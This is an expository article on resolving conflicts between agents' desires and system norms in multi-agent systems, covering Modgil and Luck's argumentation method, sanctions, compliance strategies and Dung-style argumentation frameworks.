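# Resolving Conflicts Between an Agent's Desires and a System's Norms Through Argument, Reward and Punishment

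## Agents with their own goals in a system that has norms

A multi-agent system is a computing system in which several programs, called agents, act side by side, each choosing its own actions in pursuit of goals. Some multi-agent systems are open, meaning that agents built by different parties can join them and nobody can foresee every situation that will arise. Lopez y Lopez (2003), in *Social Power and Norms*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Southampton, gives virtual organisations, markets and coalitions as examples, and observes that their members need not share interests or trust one another. Norms, which are the system's rules about what an agent must, may or must not do, keep order among the members.

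An agent's own goals can clash with a system's norms. The people who run the system could make violations impossible, let each agent decide whether to comply, or have the agent and the system's enforcers argue the matter out. In such an argument, a punishment or reward counts as an argument for compliance, and the agent may answer that the punishment is too weak to matter or that the enforcer has its facts wrong. Sanjay Modgil and Michael Luck, computer scientists at King's College London, set out this method in *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and Normative Goals* in 2008. They combined an established model of an agent's internal workings with a model of norms in which punishments and rewards are themselves goals.

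### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The agent follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which Rao and Georgeff (1995) explained in *BDI Agents* with the example of an air-traffic system then under test at Sydney airport. The system has to estimate when each aircraft will arrive, put the arrivals in order and send instructions to the pilots while the wind keeps changing. No single sensor reading can supply the information it needs about its surroundings, so it stores and updates that information as its beliefs. It also keeps a record of the objectives it is supposed to achieve, which are its desires. Desires may be incompatible. For example, the system can have instructions to land one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01 and to use the runway as fully as possible, even though it cannot do all three.

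An agent's intention is the course of action it chose last. In Rao and Georgeff's approach, the agent stores this choice and reconsiders it only when something significant happens. An agent that reconsidered everything at each step would spend its time calculating, and the world might change before it finished, while one that never reconsidered would sometimes pursue a plan that no longer made sense. The designer decides how firmly the agent holds to its intentions. A "blindly-committed" agent refuses any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. A "single-minded" agent drops a commitment when its beliefs call for it, and an "open-minded" one also lets changed desires undo a commitment.

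The mental vocabulary is shorthand. On Rao and Georgeff's account, beliefs may be no more than a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. The scheme also applies to newer agents built around generative models. According to *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), an intention in these agents takes the form of a structured plan, a workflow or a queue of tool calls, and a filter such as a feasibility check or human approval determines when a candidate goal becomes an intention. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) raises the question of whether a language model can genuinely believe or desire anything, or merely simulates doing so. Modgil and Luck's method does not depend on the answer, because it requires only that an agent has beliefs, goals and commitments in a form from which it can build arguments.

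In Modgil and Luck's version, each agent has three stores. The belief base holds facts and rules, the goal base holds rules for deriving goals from what the agent believes and already intends, and the intention base holds the goals the agent has committed to. An intention stays in the intention base until a plan realises it. Treating an intention as a goal departs slightly from Rao and Georgeff, who treat it as a course of action. Modgil and Luck leave planning out of their model.

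### What a norm is

Norms can be legal, social or ethical. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives as examples traffic law for autonomous vehicles, queuing in public places and fairness in automated decisions, respectively. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with norms, separates regulative norms from constitutive ones. Regulative norms are obligations, permissions and prohibitions, written with the operators **O**, **P** and **F**. Constitutive norms define what counts as what within an institution, for example that a certain message counts as signing a contract. The conflicts discussed here are with regulative norms.

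*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) illustrates all three kinds of regulative norm in a team where people and software agents write programs together. A prohibition forbids an agent from checking in code that leaks private data. An obligation requires it to scan for security and privacy flaws before checking code in. A permission lets the team's lead agent create new branches of the code. Only the prohibition and the obligation can conflict with what an agent wants, because a permission requires nothing of the agent that holds it.

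Agents in a normative multiagent system can break its rules, unlike ordinary software with built-in restrictions. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defines such a system as one in which the norms are explicitly represented, the agents can decide whether to follow them, and the normative system specifies how, and how far, the agents may change them. The paper therefore describes norms as "soft constraints". The system needs ways to detect violations and respond, for instance by punishing violation or rewarding good behaviour.

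Modgil and Luck took their account of norms from López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*. The framework grew out of Lopez y Lopez's thesis, which Luck supervised. Its authors wanted a single description that would fit every type of norm, so that an agent could reason about all of them in the same way. In their model a norm has seven parts:

- the normative goals, which are the states the norm requires or rules out
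- the addressees, the agents who must satisfy those goals
- the beneficiaries, if there are any
- the context in which the norm applies
- the exceptions, in which nobody may punish an addressee for failing to comply
- the rewards
- the punishments

The first, second and fourth of these must not be empty, because a norm that demands nothing, addresses nobody or never applies makes no sense. The context must not overlap with the exceptions, and the rewards must not overlap with the punishments. A norm may have neither rewards nor punishments, and López y López and colleagues note that agents comply with some norms of this kind.

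Other models describe a norm as a list of actions to perform or avoid. López y López and colleagues preferred to describe it as a set of goals, because they thought an autonomous agent should be free to choose how to bring about the required state. This also allows a norm's demands to be compared directly with the agent's own wishes, since both are expressed as goals.

### The conference in Hawaii

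Modgil and Luck use one scenario throughout. An agent intends to attend a conference in Hawaii and wants to stay on Waikiki beach because it believes the weather will be hot. The system has a norm that anyone attending a conference must stay in a cheap hotel, and a cheap hotel in Hawaii will not be on Waikiki beach. The agent also has two intentions unrelated to hotels: to attend a meeting in Leipzig, for which it needs funding, and to have a laptop. One of the system's enforcers can deny it the money for Leipzig, and another can offer it a laptop.

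### Four kinds of goal

The agent's wish to stay on the beach is a desire, an individual goal it has not yet committed to. It derives this desire from a rule that if Hawaii is hot and it is going to a conference there, it wants to stay on Waikiki. A desire thus depends on beliefs and lapses if they turn out to be false. If the agent learned that the week would be cool, it would have no reason to ask for the beach, and there would be no conflict to resolve.

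Staying in a cheap hotel is a normative goal, the goal that the agent would adopt if it complied with the norm. It also follows from a rule, which applies when someone intends to attend a conference. Modgil and Luck allow this rule to be in the agent's own goal base or in that of a system agent that informs others of their obligations.

Denying the funding is a punishment goal and providing the laptop is a reward goal. Both belong to enforcement agents, which punish violations or reward compliance on the system's behalf. López y López and colleagues call those that punish "defenders" and those that reward "promoters". Denying the money is a punishment only from the point of view of the agent that loses it. To the enforcer, it is a goal like any other, with its own conditions. In the scenario, the enforcer denies funding only for meetings unconnected with a European Union project. Because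 this goal depends on a belief about the meeting, the punished agent can contest the punishment by contesting the belief.

A sanction, in this model, is therefore something that another agent sets out to achieve. It has no force of its own. It affects its target only through what the target is already trying to do, and Lopez y Lopez's thesis defines the two ways in which this can happen. One goal benefits another if it is a subgoal of it, that is, a step towards it. One goal hinders another if it conflicts with some subgoal of it:

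benefits(*g*, *h*) if *g* is a subgoal of *h*

hinders(*g*, *h*) if there is a goal *k* such that *k* is a subgoal of *h* and *g* conflicts with *k*

Every goal counts as a subgoal of itself, so a direct conflict is also a case of hindering. In the scenario the conflict is indirect. Having funding is a subgoal of attending the Leipzig meeting, and the enforcer's goal of denying the funds conflicts with having them, so it hinders the trip. Providing a laptop is a step towards the agent having one, so it benefits the agent's intention to have a laptop. Neither the denial nor the gift affects where the agent sleeps in Hawaii, but the enforcers connect them to the hotel by making them depend on whether the agent complies.

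Hindering a goal is weaker than preventing it. Lopez y Lopez points out that an agent may reach a hindered goal by another route. For example, an agent with a second source of travel money could still go to Leipzig.

Modgil and Luck keep the two relations but apply them to intentions. A punishment goal must hinder something in the target's intention base, and a reward goal must benefit something in it. Refusing to pay for a trip to Leipzig doesn't punish an agent that has no plans to go. López y López and colleagues describe a "pressured" strategy, in which an agent obeys only under threat. Such an agent therefore rejects a norm if the attached punishments hinder none of its goals, even when compliance would do it no harm.

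An enforcer accordingly has to know what its target intends. Modgil and Luck simply grant it this knowledge. If *B*ᵢ is the belief base of agent *i*, *G*ᵢ its goal base and *I*ᵢ its intention base, then agent *i* builds its arguments from

*B*ᵢ ∪ *G*ᵢ ∪ (*I*₁ ∪ … ∪ *I*ₙ)

so that it reasons from its own beliefs and goal rules but from the intentions of all *n* agents. For colleagues who share a travel budget this is plausible enough. It is a strong assumption for an open system, where an agent that expects enforcers to use its intentions against it has a motive to conceal them.

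### A project on electronic contracts

Modgil and Luck presented their paper on 12 May 2008 at a workshop on argumentation in multi-agent systems in Estoril, Portugal. Springer published the proceedings in 2009, according to dblp's bibliographic record, *ArgMAS 2008*. The paper also appeared under the same title in the proceedings of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany (Modgil and Luck, 2009).

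Part of the money came from CONTRACT, a project funded by the European Commission. According to CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, CONTRACT aimed to develop software that would set up and manage electronic business contracts while a system was running, formally verify their properties and monitor whether the parties kept to them. The project's designers hoped to check a business system at the level of obligations, commitments and rights instead of detailed program code. *Case Studies for Contract-based Systems* (Jakob, Pěchouček and colleagues, 2008), which Luck co-authored, presents electronic contracting as one way of regulating agents, in which the system represents each party's responsibilities explicitly and all parties agree to them. Parties to a contract have their own interests and may later find that a clause conflicts with those interests. Modgil and Luck address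 this problem in general form. Their paper offers definitions and the hotel example but no business contract or experiment, and it leaves algorithms, rules for the dialogue and a prototype to later work.

### Norms that do not motivate by themselves

In a footnote, Modgil and Luck say that they take an "externalist" view of norms and reject the "internalist" view that norms are intrinsically motivating. The terms come from moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains internalism as the thesis that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without feeling at least some motivation to do it. Externalists hold that the judgment motivates a person only in combination with a desire. The two sides disagree about the amoralist, someone who makes moral judgments and is wholly indifferent to them. Internalists generally hold that such a person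 is impossible unless the judgment is insincere or confused or the person is irrational, while externalists see no contradiction in the idea. People's motives tend to change when their moral judgments do, which is a serious argument for internalism. Externalists must explain this by some further desire, such as a desire to be moral.

Modgil and Luck do not need to win this debate, because the designer of a software agent decides what motivates it. Lopez y Lopez describes earlier models whose agents always comply, or always put their social responsibilities above their own goals, much as an internalist would expect. She objects on practical grounds that such agents cannot decide that a goal is important enough to break a norm and accept the punishment, or leave one society for another that suits them better. Externalism is also preferable in an open system because whoever runs the system did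 not build the agents that join it and cannot count on them to care about its norms, but can safely assume that they have goals of some kind.

In Modgil and Luck's framework, an agent may comply with a norm in response to a threat or an offer, but it may also comply because it accepts an argument that the norm matters more than its desire. The norm's existence does not supply that argument, so some agent has to put it forward, and the agent that wants the beach hotel can dispute it.

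## Rigid enforcement and free choice, and what each costs

The people who run a system can handle the cheap-hotel norm in four ways, each leaving the agent more freedom than the last. The first is regimentation, which makes violation impossible by removing the forbidden action. For instance, the booking software might list only cheap hotels. Second, they can list every hotel and attach a fixed sanction, so that an agent that books a room on the beach automatically loses its funding for Leipzig. Third, they can keep the sanction but let the agent dispute it, as Modgil and Luck propose. Fourth, they can announce the norm and leave the decision to the agent. Fixed sanctions and free choice often go together, since an agent that decides alone may still take a known punishment into account.

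### Removing the forbidden action

The great advantage of regimentation is that designers can prove in advance that it works. They describe the system as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another, and impose a norm by deleting the transitions that stand for forbidden actions. A model checker, a program that examines every state the system can still reach, then checks whether any sequence of actions leads to the outcome the norm is meant to prevent. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, argue against relying on regimentation in open systems but accept that this approach is highly effective for verifying a set of norms. Sanctions cannot provide the same guarantee, because an agent may decide that the violation is worth the punishment. Regimentation also works whatever the agents want, so the system needs no enforcers or knowledge of their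 intentions.

One objection to rigid enforcement is that a rule nobody can break is not a norm, an argument Bench-Capon and Modgil attribute to Jones and Sergot (1992), among others. An agent in a regimented system can only comply or stay out, just as a chess player cannot move a rook diagonally and still be playing chess. Bench-Capon and Modgil add Kant's view that obeying the law has moral worth only if one does it for the law's sake, and they agree that nobody deserves praise for doing right when it was impossible to do otherwise. They concede that this may not matter for machines, as long as the machines behave lawfully. The objection is mostly about what counts as a norm, which makes no difference to a park manager who wants to keep cars out with a row of bollards.

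Bench-Capon and Modgil use the park example, which comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, to show a more practical difficulty with regimentation. Bollards keep vehicles out of a park, and a model checker can confirm that no car will get in. Then someone has a heart attack in the middle of the park, and the bollards stop the ambulance too. The norm was meant to keep park users safe, but in this case one of them dies because it is enforced. The model checker's proof was correct, but it covered only the situations in the model.

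An exception for ambulances would fix this case, but Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that one can always think of another exception. The rule that birds fly, for example, has exceptions for penguins, injured birds, dead parrots and birds with their feet set in concrete. The manager could instead install bollards that an emergency crew can lower, but the crew could then break the rule and would have to judge when to do so.

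Lopez y Lopez gives a similar case in which the norm protects the machine itself. A robotic lawnmower has instructions to avoid lakes, but it can avoid hitting a child only by veering towards a lake. Making it unable to do so would protect the lawnmower but cause it to hit the child.

Fixed sanctions leave the forbidden action available, so the ambulance could enter the park. But the driver would still face the fine, and Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that the threat of punishment can make matters worse by discouraging a violation that ought to happen.

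### Selfish and social agents

An agent that decides alone needs some procedure for choosing between a norm and a desire. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, proposed one based on rank. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and the agent has a component for each. The components contain rules of the form "if φ, then *w*". The agent starts from its observations, which nothing can override, and adds conclusions to them one at a time. If *E* is the set of conclusions it has reached so far, a rule applies when

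φ ∈ *E* and ¬*w* ∉ *E*

that is, when its condition holds and nothing already in the set contradicts its conclusion. When several rules apply, the agent uses the highest-ranked one, adds the conclusion and looks again, until no rule is left to apply. Each conclusion blocks any later rule that would contradict it, so the order in which the agent consults its components decides the conflict.

Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ranked in 24 orders. Broersen and colleagues keep the six that put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires overrule its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. An agent is "selfish" if it ranks desires above obligations and "social" if it does the reverse. If it ranks intentions above both, it is also "simple-minded" or stable, since new wishes and duties do not easily disturb its commitments.

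One of their examples closely resembles the conference in Hawaii. An agent intends to go to a conference and desires a luxury hotel, but it has an obligation not to stay in one if it goes. If the agent is stable, its intention to attend enters the set first. If it is also social, the obligation comes next and adds "no luxury hotel", which blocks the desire. If it is selfish instead, the desire comes next and adds the luxury hotel, which blocks the obligation.

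Because the order applies to whole categories, a selfish agent breaks a serious obligation to satisfy a trivial desire, and a social agent gives up something it badly wants to follow a minor rule. The order also cannot handle every conflict. Broersen and colleagues take from earlier work the example of Al, who owes one task to Bob and an incompatible task to Chris, and who must tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's. The duty to tell Bob does not exist until Al has decided, yet the prospect of it should influence his decision. A fuller version of the architecture therefore works out several complete sets of conclusions, including their consequences, before a separate component selects one. In either version, other agents affect the agent only through the obligations it already has, so no enforcer can intervene with a threat or an offer. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) continued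 this work in a project on agents that make explicit their reasons for adopting goals and forming intentions.

### Nine strategies for compliance

An agent can be more selective if it considers the particular norm and its sanctions. Lopez y Lopez describes nine strategies for doing this, which build on her earlier work with Luck and d'Inverno.

| Strategy | The agent complies with a norm when |
|---|---|
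| Social | it always complies |
| Rebellious | it never complies |
| Fearful | the norm carries any punishment |
| Greedy | the norm carries any reward |
| Pressured | the punishment would hinder goals that matter more to it than the goals compliance would hinder |
| Opportunistic | the reward would benefit goals that matter more to it than the goals compliance would hinder |
| Simple imitation | other agents comply |
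| Reasoned imitation | it has seen another agent rewarded for complying |
| Reciprocation | an agent that benefits from the norm has helped it before |

The entries for the pressured and opportunistic strategies describe norms that conflict with the agent's goals. If there is no conflict, a pressured agent complies when the punishment would hinder one of its goals, and an opportunistic agent complies when the reward would benefit one. An agent may also use one strategy for norms that conflict with its goals and another for norms that do not.

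Applied to Hawaii, the pressured strategy compares the importance of two goals. The agent books the cheap hotel if the Leipzig meeting matters more to it than the beach, and otherwise it books the beach and accepts the loss of the funding. Lopez y Lopez also specifies what happens to the agent's goals afterwards. If *G* is the set of goals before the decision, the new set is

*G*′ = (*G* ∪ *N*) \ (*H* ∪ *R* ∪ *P*)

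where *N* contains the normative goals of the norms it has accepted, *H* the goals that those normative goals hinder, *R* the goals that the rewards will achieve on its behalf, and *P* the goals that the punishments for rejected norms will hinder. An agent that chooses the beach therefore drops Leipzig from its goals and does not contest the punishment.

An agent can also avoid a norm by leaving the system or never joining it. *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies* (López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, 2004) proposes that an agent should join a society if the goals it expects membership to help are at least as important as the goals its new responsibilities would hinder. Joining does not commit it to obeying every norm. Some violations may be unavoidable, because a society's norms can conflict with one another and an agent can belong to more than one society. Leaving is not always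 possible. For example, an agent that has borrowed money from a credit bureau has to repay it first.

### A simulated society

Lopez y Lopez tested some of these strategies in a simulation with four kinds of agent. Social agents obeyed every norm, and rebellious agents obeyed none. Selfish agents combined the pressured and opportunistic strategies, so they complied only when sanctions made compliance worthwhile. "Social-selfish" agents obeyed any norm that did not conflict with their goals and treated the rest as selfish agents did.

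She drew up ten goals, gave each a random importance, and made each the subject of one norm with randomly chosen punishments and rewards. At every step an agent had up to three goals and up to ten active norms. Each test ran for 500 steps, and she repeated it with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the norms in conflict with the agents' goals. Four of the ten types of society contained a single kind of agent, and the other six mixed two kinds in proportions of 25 to 75, 50 to 50 and 75 to 25. The simulation applied every punishment and reward. She mainly measured the share of its own goals that an agent satisfied, the share of its norms that it obeyed, and the share of the norms meant to benefit it that other agents obeyed.

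In societies with only one kind of agent, the rebellious agents satisfied the fewest goals, because nobody did anything for anybody else. Social and social-selfish agents both did better than selfish ones. The ranking changed when Lopez y Lopez mixed the kinds. Rebellious agents then satisfied more of their goals than the agents they lived among, since they benefited from the others' compliance and gave nothing back. In societies of selfish and social agents, a larger proportion of social agents helped everyone, but the social agents always did worse than their selfish neighbours. Lopez y Lopez concludes that no strategy is best in itself, and she warns that exploited agents may leave, after which the exploiters would do worse too.

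This experiment is the main evidence here about the drawbacks of free choice, and it has limits. To check that 500 steps were enough, she compared ten runs of that length with ten runs of 800 steps and found no statistically significant difference. But in two of the societies the *p*-values were 0.054 and 0.067, close to the threshold of 0.05, and finding no significant difference between such small samples is only weak evidence that there is none. A more important limit is that the punishments were random and not chosen to hurt particular violators, so the success of the rebellious agents does not show that well-aimed sanctions would fail. The agents also could not argue, so the experiment does not show whether arguing would have improved the results.

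### Ranking individual norms

Gaertner and Toni (2008), in *Preferences and Assumption-Based Argumentation for Conflict-Free Normative Agents*, use argument in the agent's private decision. Their agent ranks individual norms, beliefs, desires and intentions, so it has finer control than a BOID agent, which ranks only categories. Their example is a male dancer at a traditional ballroom who finds his friend Bob attractive. One norm gives him a desire to dance with anyone attractive, and a general rule turns that desire into an intention. Another norm tells him not to intend to dance with someone of his own sex. From these rules he can derive both the intention to dance with Bob and its opposite.

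In assumption-based argumentation, an argument is a deduction that rests on assumptions, and another argument attacks it by deducing the contrary of one of them. Gaertner and Toni add an assumption to each of the two clashing rules, in effect that the rule may be used in this case, and make the other rule's conclusion the contrary of that assumption. The dancer can then no longer accept both conclusions. He can defend either one if he reasons credulously and accepts neither if he reasons sceptically, so he avoids a contradiction but still doesn't know what to do.

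His preferences between the rules determine whether he asks Bob to dance. If he ranks the prohibition above the rule that turns desires into intentions, the assumption behind the lower-ranked rule fails whenever the prohibition applies, and he does not ask. If he ranks them the other way, he asks. Only the last rule in each chain of reasoning counts, so the high rank of the norm that produced his desire makes no difference.

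Gaertner and Toni call an agent's preferences its "normative personality". These preferences may form a complete or partial ranking, which may depend on circumstances. For example, a dancer who considers himself a gentleman puts dancing before his thirst, but he may stop considering himself one after a few visits to the bar. An existing program, CaSAPI, works out which conclusions the agent can defend, but someone must first translate the agent's rules into the program's format by hand.

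All of this argument takes place inside one agent. The ballroom has no representative who can tell the dancer that he has ranked his norms badly or offer him something for changing his mind. Modgil and Luck, who knew an earlier version of the paper, similarly criticized existing work on conflicts between goals for leaving out how other agents' punishments and rewards influence a decision. Agents that weigh violations when choosing a plan have the same limitation. For example, the agent in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, decides for itself which norms to break when it could not otherwise reach a goal.

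### The case for arguing

Modgil and Luck reject both rigid enforcement and free choice. If each agent alone decides whether to comply, the system may perform badly, as it did in the simulated societies with many rebellious agents. They oppose rigid enforcement because they think those who run a system do not know enough to enforce every norm correctly.

First, the system's beliefs may be false. An enforcer that is mistaken about the Leipzig meeting will refuse to fund a trip it would otherwise have allowed, and if the sanction is fixed, an agent with the correct information cannot use it.

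Designers also cannot foresee every context in which agents will have to apply a norm, so they do not know in advance when compliance will serve the system or when a sanction will be too weak to have any effect. In some unforeseen contexts, a violation may be better for the system than compliance, and the agent can then argue that breaking the norm serves the norm's purpose. Bench-Capon and Modgil later developed this idea into a method of reasoning from values.

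These are good reasons for letting new information affect how a norm is applied, but they do not by themselves show that the agent has to argue with anyone, because a well-informed agent could simply act on what it knows. The better reason for involving the enforcer is that the agent with the most relevant knowledge often also gains from an exception. Suppose the park had a gate and an attendant instead of bollards. The ambulance driver could explain the emergency and get in. Someone looking for a parking space would also have to give a reason, and would probably not have a good one.

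### What arguing costs

The attendant example also shows what can go wrong. The explanation takes time while the patient waits, a different attendant might have refused, and a driver who only wanted to park could lie about having a patient.

Arguing over goals could delay the agent considerably. In Modgil and Luck's framework, the participants may debate each belief behind a goal before the goal can count, and an enforcer whose first punishment fails may try another. Without rules for ending such a dialogue, nothing limits how long it can last. The dialogue has to finish before the agent acts because it decides which goal the agent adopts, so an agent that must act immediately, such as a lawnmower heading for a child, needs to decide on its own.

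Behaviour also becomes harder to predict. Other members plan on the expectation that norms will hold, and a norm that is open to argument holds only until someone produces a good enough argument against it. Once all the arguments are known, formal rules determine which are accepted, so an auditor could reconstruct a decision afterwards. But no model checker can show in advance that a forbidden state is unreachable if an agent may enter it by winning a debate whose arguments are not yet known.

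Modgil and Luck do not discuss manipulation. Their agents build arguments from what they actually believe. That is a reasonable assumption about colleagues but a risky one about strangers in an open system. An agent could present false evidence about a meeting, or claim not to care about a punishment that it fears. In the hotel scenario, the offer of a laptop comes only after the threat to withhold funding has failed, so an agent that pretended not to care about Leipzig might be rewarded for obeying a norm that it would otherwise have obeyed out of fear. Under regimentation neither trick would work, because the agent would have no forbidden action to defend.

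### When regimentation is the better choice

Argument adds little in a closed system with few possible situations. Modgil and Luck allow that enforcement without discussion may suit "closed static systems", and Bench-Capon and Modgil accept regimentation where the system is simple enough for a model to cover every eventuality. In such a system, the proof covers every case, and nothing the designers didn't foresee, such as an ambulance, will arrive. But a closed system can still be unpredictable. If people walk about in a warehouse, the designers cannot foresee everything that will happen there, even if a single company built all the agents.

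Regimentation makes most sense when a single violation would do irreparable harm, there is no time to discuss it, and blocking a justified exception would do little harm. If blocking the exception could lead to a death, as it does in the park, a proof that nobody can break the rule is a reason for concern.

A system can enforce some norms rigidly and leave others open to argument. In the Hawaii scenario, the travel office's software could refuse any payment larger than the remaining budget, because arguing cannot create the missing funds. The office could still let agents argue about which hotel to spend the money on.

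## How conflicting arguments and preferences are evaluated

When an agent and an enforcer argue over a hotel, they need a rule to determine which arguments win. Modgil and Luck based theirs on the theory in Dung's (1995) *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung wanted to formalize an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", so he ignored the content of arguments and recorded only which arguments attack which.

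### Dung's framework

An argumentation framework is a pair

(*Args*, *R*)

where *Args* is a set of arguments and *R* is a set of ordered pairs of them. If (*A*, *B*) is in *R*, then *A* attacks *B*. Dung's first example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. One blames the other's government for blocking negotiations, because it does not recognise his own government. The other answers that the non-recognition is mutual. The first speaker then calls the other's government terrorist, which would justify not recognising it. Call the three arguments Blame, Reply and Terrorist. Blame and Reply attack each other, and Terrorist attacks Reply.

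A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks any member. {Blame, Terrorist} is conflict-free and {Blame, Reply} is not.

An argument is acceptable with respect to a set *S* if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of *S* attacks the attacker. Blame is acceptable with respect to {Terrorist}, because its only attacker is Reply and Terrorist attacks Reply. Reply is not acceptable with respect to {Reply}, because Terrorist attacks Reply and Reply does not attack Terrorist.

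A conflict-free set is admissible if all its members are acceptable with respect to it, so that someone who held exactly those arguments could defend them all. {Blame} is admissible because Blame attacks Reply in return. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. {Blame} is not one, because it is contained in {Blame, Terrorist}, which is also admissible and is the only preferred extension here.

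An argument is justified if it belongs to every preferred extension. The arguments Blame and Terrorist are therefore justified, and the first speaker wins unless somebody answers the charge of terrorism.

A framework often has several preferred extensions. In a standard example, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and another is that he was not a pacifist, because he was a Republican. The two attack each other, each forms a preferred extension by itself, and neither is justified. Dung proved that every framework has at least one preferred extension, but that extension may be empty. If *A* attacks *B*, *B* attacks *C* and *C* attacks *A*, no argument can defend itself and only the empty set is admissible.

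Dung also defined a more cautious outcome, the grounded extension. It starts with the unattacked arguments, adds those they defend, and continues until there is nothing left to add. In the quarrel this adds Terrorist and then Blame, while in the Nixon case the grounded extension is empty.

Under Dung's "fundamental lemma", if a set of arguments *S* is admissible and two arguments are each acceptable with respect to *S*, then adding one of them to *S* leaves the set admissible and the other argument still acceptable. Much of the extended theory is designed to preserve this property.

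### Why a fixed ranking is not enough

In Modgil and Luck's example, the agent that wants to stay on Waikiki beach has to show that Hawaii will be hot. Another agent argues that it will be cool, according to the BBC (Cool), and the first replies that it will be hot, according to CNN (Hot). These arguments attack each other, like the two arguments about Nixon, so neither is justified.

A ranking of the arguments would break the tie. In a preference-based framework, an attack is a defeat unless the target is stronger than the attacker, and Dung's definitions then apply to the defeats. *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (2024) still starts from such a framework. Value-based frameworks work similarly but rank arguments by the values they promote. If the BBC ranks above CNN, Cool defeats Hot but Hot does not defeat Cool, so Cool is justified.

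But the agents may disagree about the ranking. The agent that wants the beach can reply that CNN has the better record, and a fixed ranking cannot take that reply into account. Letting each agent apply its own ranking would not help, because each would then conclude that it had won. Dvořák, Gaggl and colleagues (2015), in *Reduction-Based Approaches to Implement Modgil's Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, find the same limitation in several earlier ways of adding preferences, all of which assume fixed preferences. Modgil's solution was to turn preferences into arguments. He and Luck used an early version of this theory. Modgil gives the full account in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (2009).

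### Attacks on attacks

An extended argumentation framework has three parts:

(*Args*, *R*, *D*)

*Args* and *R* are as before. *D* contains pairs (*C*, (*A*, *B*)), which mean that argument *C* attacks *A*'s attack on *B*. Usually *C* is a preference argument that *B* is stronger than *A*.

Suppose the system's agent adds that the BBC is more trustworthy than CNN. This argument, Trust, attacks Hot's attack on Cool. It does not attack Hot itself, because a less trustworthy forecast may still be right. An attack on Hot would wrongly rule out CNN's forecast even if the BBC withdrew its own.

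Whether an attack succeeds now depends on which preference arguments one accepts. Relative to a set *S*,

*A* defeats *B* if (*A*, *B*) ∈ *R* and no *C* in *S* has (*C*, (*A*, *B*)) ∈ *D*

Hot thus defeats Cool relative to the empty set, but not relative to {Trust}.

The definition of a conflict-free set also changes to allow an argument and its attacker in the same set, provided that the attacked argument does not attack back and the set contains an argument that cancels the attack. Two arguments that attack each other, such as one that it is cool and one that it is hot, can never belong to the same conflict-free set, whatever the preferences.

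A related rule for *D* requires two arguments to attack each other if one cancels *A*'s attack on *B* and the other cancels *B*'s attack on *A*, since they express opposite preferences. Dvořák and colleagues call this rule essential to proving the fundamental lemma. In the weather dispute, for example, let Accuracy be the argument that CNN is statistically more accurate, which cancels Cool's attack on Hot. If Trust and Accuracy did not attack each other, {Hot, Trust, Accuracy} would be admissible. Cool would be acceptable with respect to this set because Trust cancels Hot's attack on Cool, but adding Cool would put two arguments that attack each other in the same set.

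Acceptability also needs a safeguard. Suppose the debate so far contains only Cool, Hot and Trust. Cool attacks Hot, and Hot's counterattack succeeds relative to the set {Hot} because Trust is not in that set. {Hot} would therefore be admissible under Dung's definition of acceptability, and an agent could defend its forecast by declining to accept Trust, which nobody had answered. The fundamental lemma would also fail, since adding the unattacked Trust to {Hot} would leave Hot without a defence.

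Modgil prevents this by requiring each counterattack used in a defence to have a reinstatement set, which is a set of defeats by members of *S* that includes the counterattack. If an argument attacks the attack on which any defeat in the set is based, the set must also include a defeat of that argument. An argument *A* is acceptable with respect to *S* if, whenever an argument *B* defeats *A* relative to *S*, a member of *S* defeats *B* and this defeat has a reinstatement set. {Hot} fails the test because it contains nothing that defeats Trust.

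Admissible sets, preferred extensions and justified arguments then have the same definitions as in Dung's framework, with the new meanings of "conflict-free" and "acceptable".

### The weather dispute, argument by argument

The agent that wants the beach answers the Trust argument with the Accuracy argument. It then adds an argument, here called Rigour, that a statistical comparison is a better test than instincts about whom to trust. The table shows the preferred extensions after each contribution.

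| Argument added | What it attacks | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | nothing yet | {Cool} |
| Hot | Cool, which attacks it in return | {Cool} and {Hot} |
| Trust | Hot's attack on Cool | {Cool, Trust} |
| Accuracy | Cool's attack on Hot, and Trust, which attacks it in return | {Cool, Trust} and {Hot, Accuracy} |
| Rigour | Trust's attack on Accuracy | {Hot, Accuracy, Rigour} |

Adding Accuracy brings back the deadlock over the weather and creates a second one over how to compare the sources. Rigour resolves both by cancelling Trust's attack on Accuracy. Accuracy then defeats Trust, which leaves nothing to cancel Hot's attack on Cool, while Accuracy still cancels Cool's attack on Hot. The justified arguments are Hot, Accuracy and Rigour, and the agent may then argue for the beach.

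Rigour is accepted because nobody has answered it. If the other agent objected that the statistics covered only mainland cities, and nobody could answer that objection, Rigour would be defeated and the two previous extensions would return, each with the new objection added. The framework evaluates only the arguments the participants have put forward, so it cannot detect a missing relevant argument or a false premise.

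### When both sides of an attack survive

Cool and Hot contradict each other, so one of them must be rejected. Other objections give a reason against an argument without contradicting it. Modgil and Luck mention an argument for an action and an objection that the action costs too much. The objection attacks the argument, but the argument doesn't attack the objection because it gives no reason to think the cost is low.

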